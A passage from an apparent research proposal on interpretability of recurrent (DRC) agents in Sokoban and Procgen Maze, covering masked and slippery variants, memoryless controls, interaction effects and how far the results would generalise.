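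**Capacity.** A masked agent must fit both a map and a plan into the 96 channels that hold only a plan in the ordinary game. It may have to use one channel for several purposes, so this lack of space could make it harder to read. Experimenters can test this by repeating the masked and ordinary versions with twice as many channels per layer. If the difference in readability disappears, limited capacity caused it. Widening the layers is probably safer than adding new ones, because when Wang and colleagues varied their memory networks, more layers tended to hurt performance on visible games, while a larger recurrent state tended to help agents cope with hidden information.

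### Controls without memory, and a second game

Training an agent that can't remember anything would show how much memory each condition demands. The simplest choice is the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, although it has 3.07 million weights compared with 1.29 million in the DRC network. A closer match would be a DRC network whose recurrent state is reset before every move, in both training and testing. It would have the same number of weights and the same nine layers of computation as the original DRC network, but it couldn't carry anything from one move to the next. Three runs in each pilot cell would add 1.5 billion transitions.

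If the memoryless agent solves masked levels nearly as often as the ordinary DRC agent, the mask is too weak to test memory. In the slippery game with a full view, both agents can see everything, so slips should not widen the gap between them much. If they do, the DRC agent is probably gaining from the plan it carries forward after a slip. In the hidden-target game, the memoryless agent should fail almost completely with the long delay. With the short delay, it can still push a box in a useful direction on the one step in five when the targets are visible.

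Repeating the experiments in Procgen's Maze would show whether the results depend on Sokoban. Maze's built-in memory mode enlarges the world as well as restricting the view, so the experimenters should use the ordinary mazes and cover squares far from the agent in the rendered image. This keeps the maze size, camera position and scale the same. In the largest mazes, some pixels contain parts of two squares, and the mask should include any pixel that shows part of a covered square.

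Both the masked and the visible maze need a network with a recurrent layer, because the published maze network has no memory. In both versions, the cheese must also be able to appear anywhere in the maze. If it always appeared in the top right, the agent could learn to go there without seeing it or remembering where it was.

The experimenters would mainly measure whether the channels that mark the cheese stay active at its location after it leaves the agent's view. They could then move that activity elsewhere and see whether the mouse goes there. Slips are also simpler to study in the maze than in Sokoban, because the mouse can always walk back. If an agent becomes cautious on a slippery Sokoban board but not in a slippery maze, irreversible mistakes are the likely reason.

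### When the conditions combine

Some effects may appear only when two conditions occur together. The clearest case is a slip that the agent can't see. In a dark room, the agent can work out its position from the moves it has made, as long as those moves are reliable. If one move in ten fails, the chance that four moves in a row all worked is 66%, so the agent can't be sure where it is. Only the combination of darkness and slips requires the agent to consider several possible positions at once.

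The masked board in the full design never hides the result of a slip, because the window moves with the agent and keeps the agent and any box it accidentally pushes in view. An extra version could darken a fixed part of the board and hide everything there, including the agent. While the agent is in the dark, the channels that mark its position should be active at one square if moves are reliable, but at several if moves can slip and the agent has learned a belief about where it is.

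Two other combinations, hidden targets with slips and hidden targets with a mask, may change what an agent stores. When targets are hidden but moves are reliable, remembering a finished route is often enough. A slip can make that route useless, and the agent then needs to know where the target was. With a mask, the agent can't plan a complete route while the targets are visible if it hasn't yet seen the walls between them and the boxes. Both conditions should therefore favour remembering targets over remembering routes. The path channels might become less informative and the target channels more informative, and researchers who measured only the path channels would report that the agent had become harder to explain.

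The choice of scale can also affect whether two conditions seem to make each other worse. Suppose agents solve 97% of levels in the control, 80% with a mask, 90% with slips and 60% with both. Adding the losses in percentage points gives an expected 73% with both, so 60% is worse than expected. But if the researchers add the effects on the logarithm of the odds, a common choice for percentages near 100, the expected figure is 53%, so 60% is better than expected. They should choose the scale before they see the results.

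### Would the results apply outside Sokoban?

A reasonable objection is that these experiments would explain only a few variants of one puzzle. The DRC network is unusually well suited to Sokoban, since both work on a grid and involve mostly local changes. The masked version keeps that advantage because the board's frame of reference stays fixed, which isn't the case for a robot with a moving camera.

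The objection is strongest for details such as specific channels and kernels, because there is little reason to expect the same ones in a transformer that plays a different game. Even the maze experiment would add only one more grid world. A finding about which information agents keep in memory might apply more widely, but researchers would have to test that separately.

The experiments can still settle some general claims. One masked agent that plays well and whose routes remain easy to read and edit would be enough to show that hidden information doesn't always make an agent hard to explain. If every masked agent proved hard to read, the result would be less conclusive, because the cause might be Sokoban, the DRC network or tools that researchers developed for a visible board.
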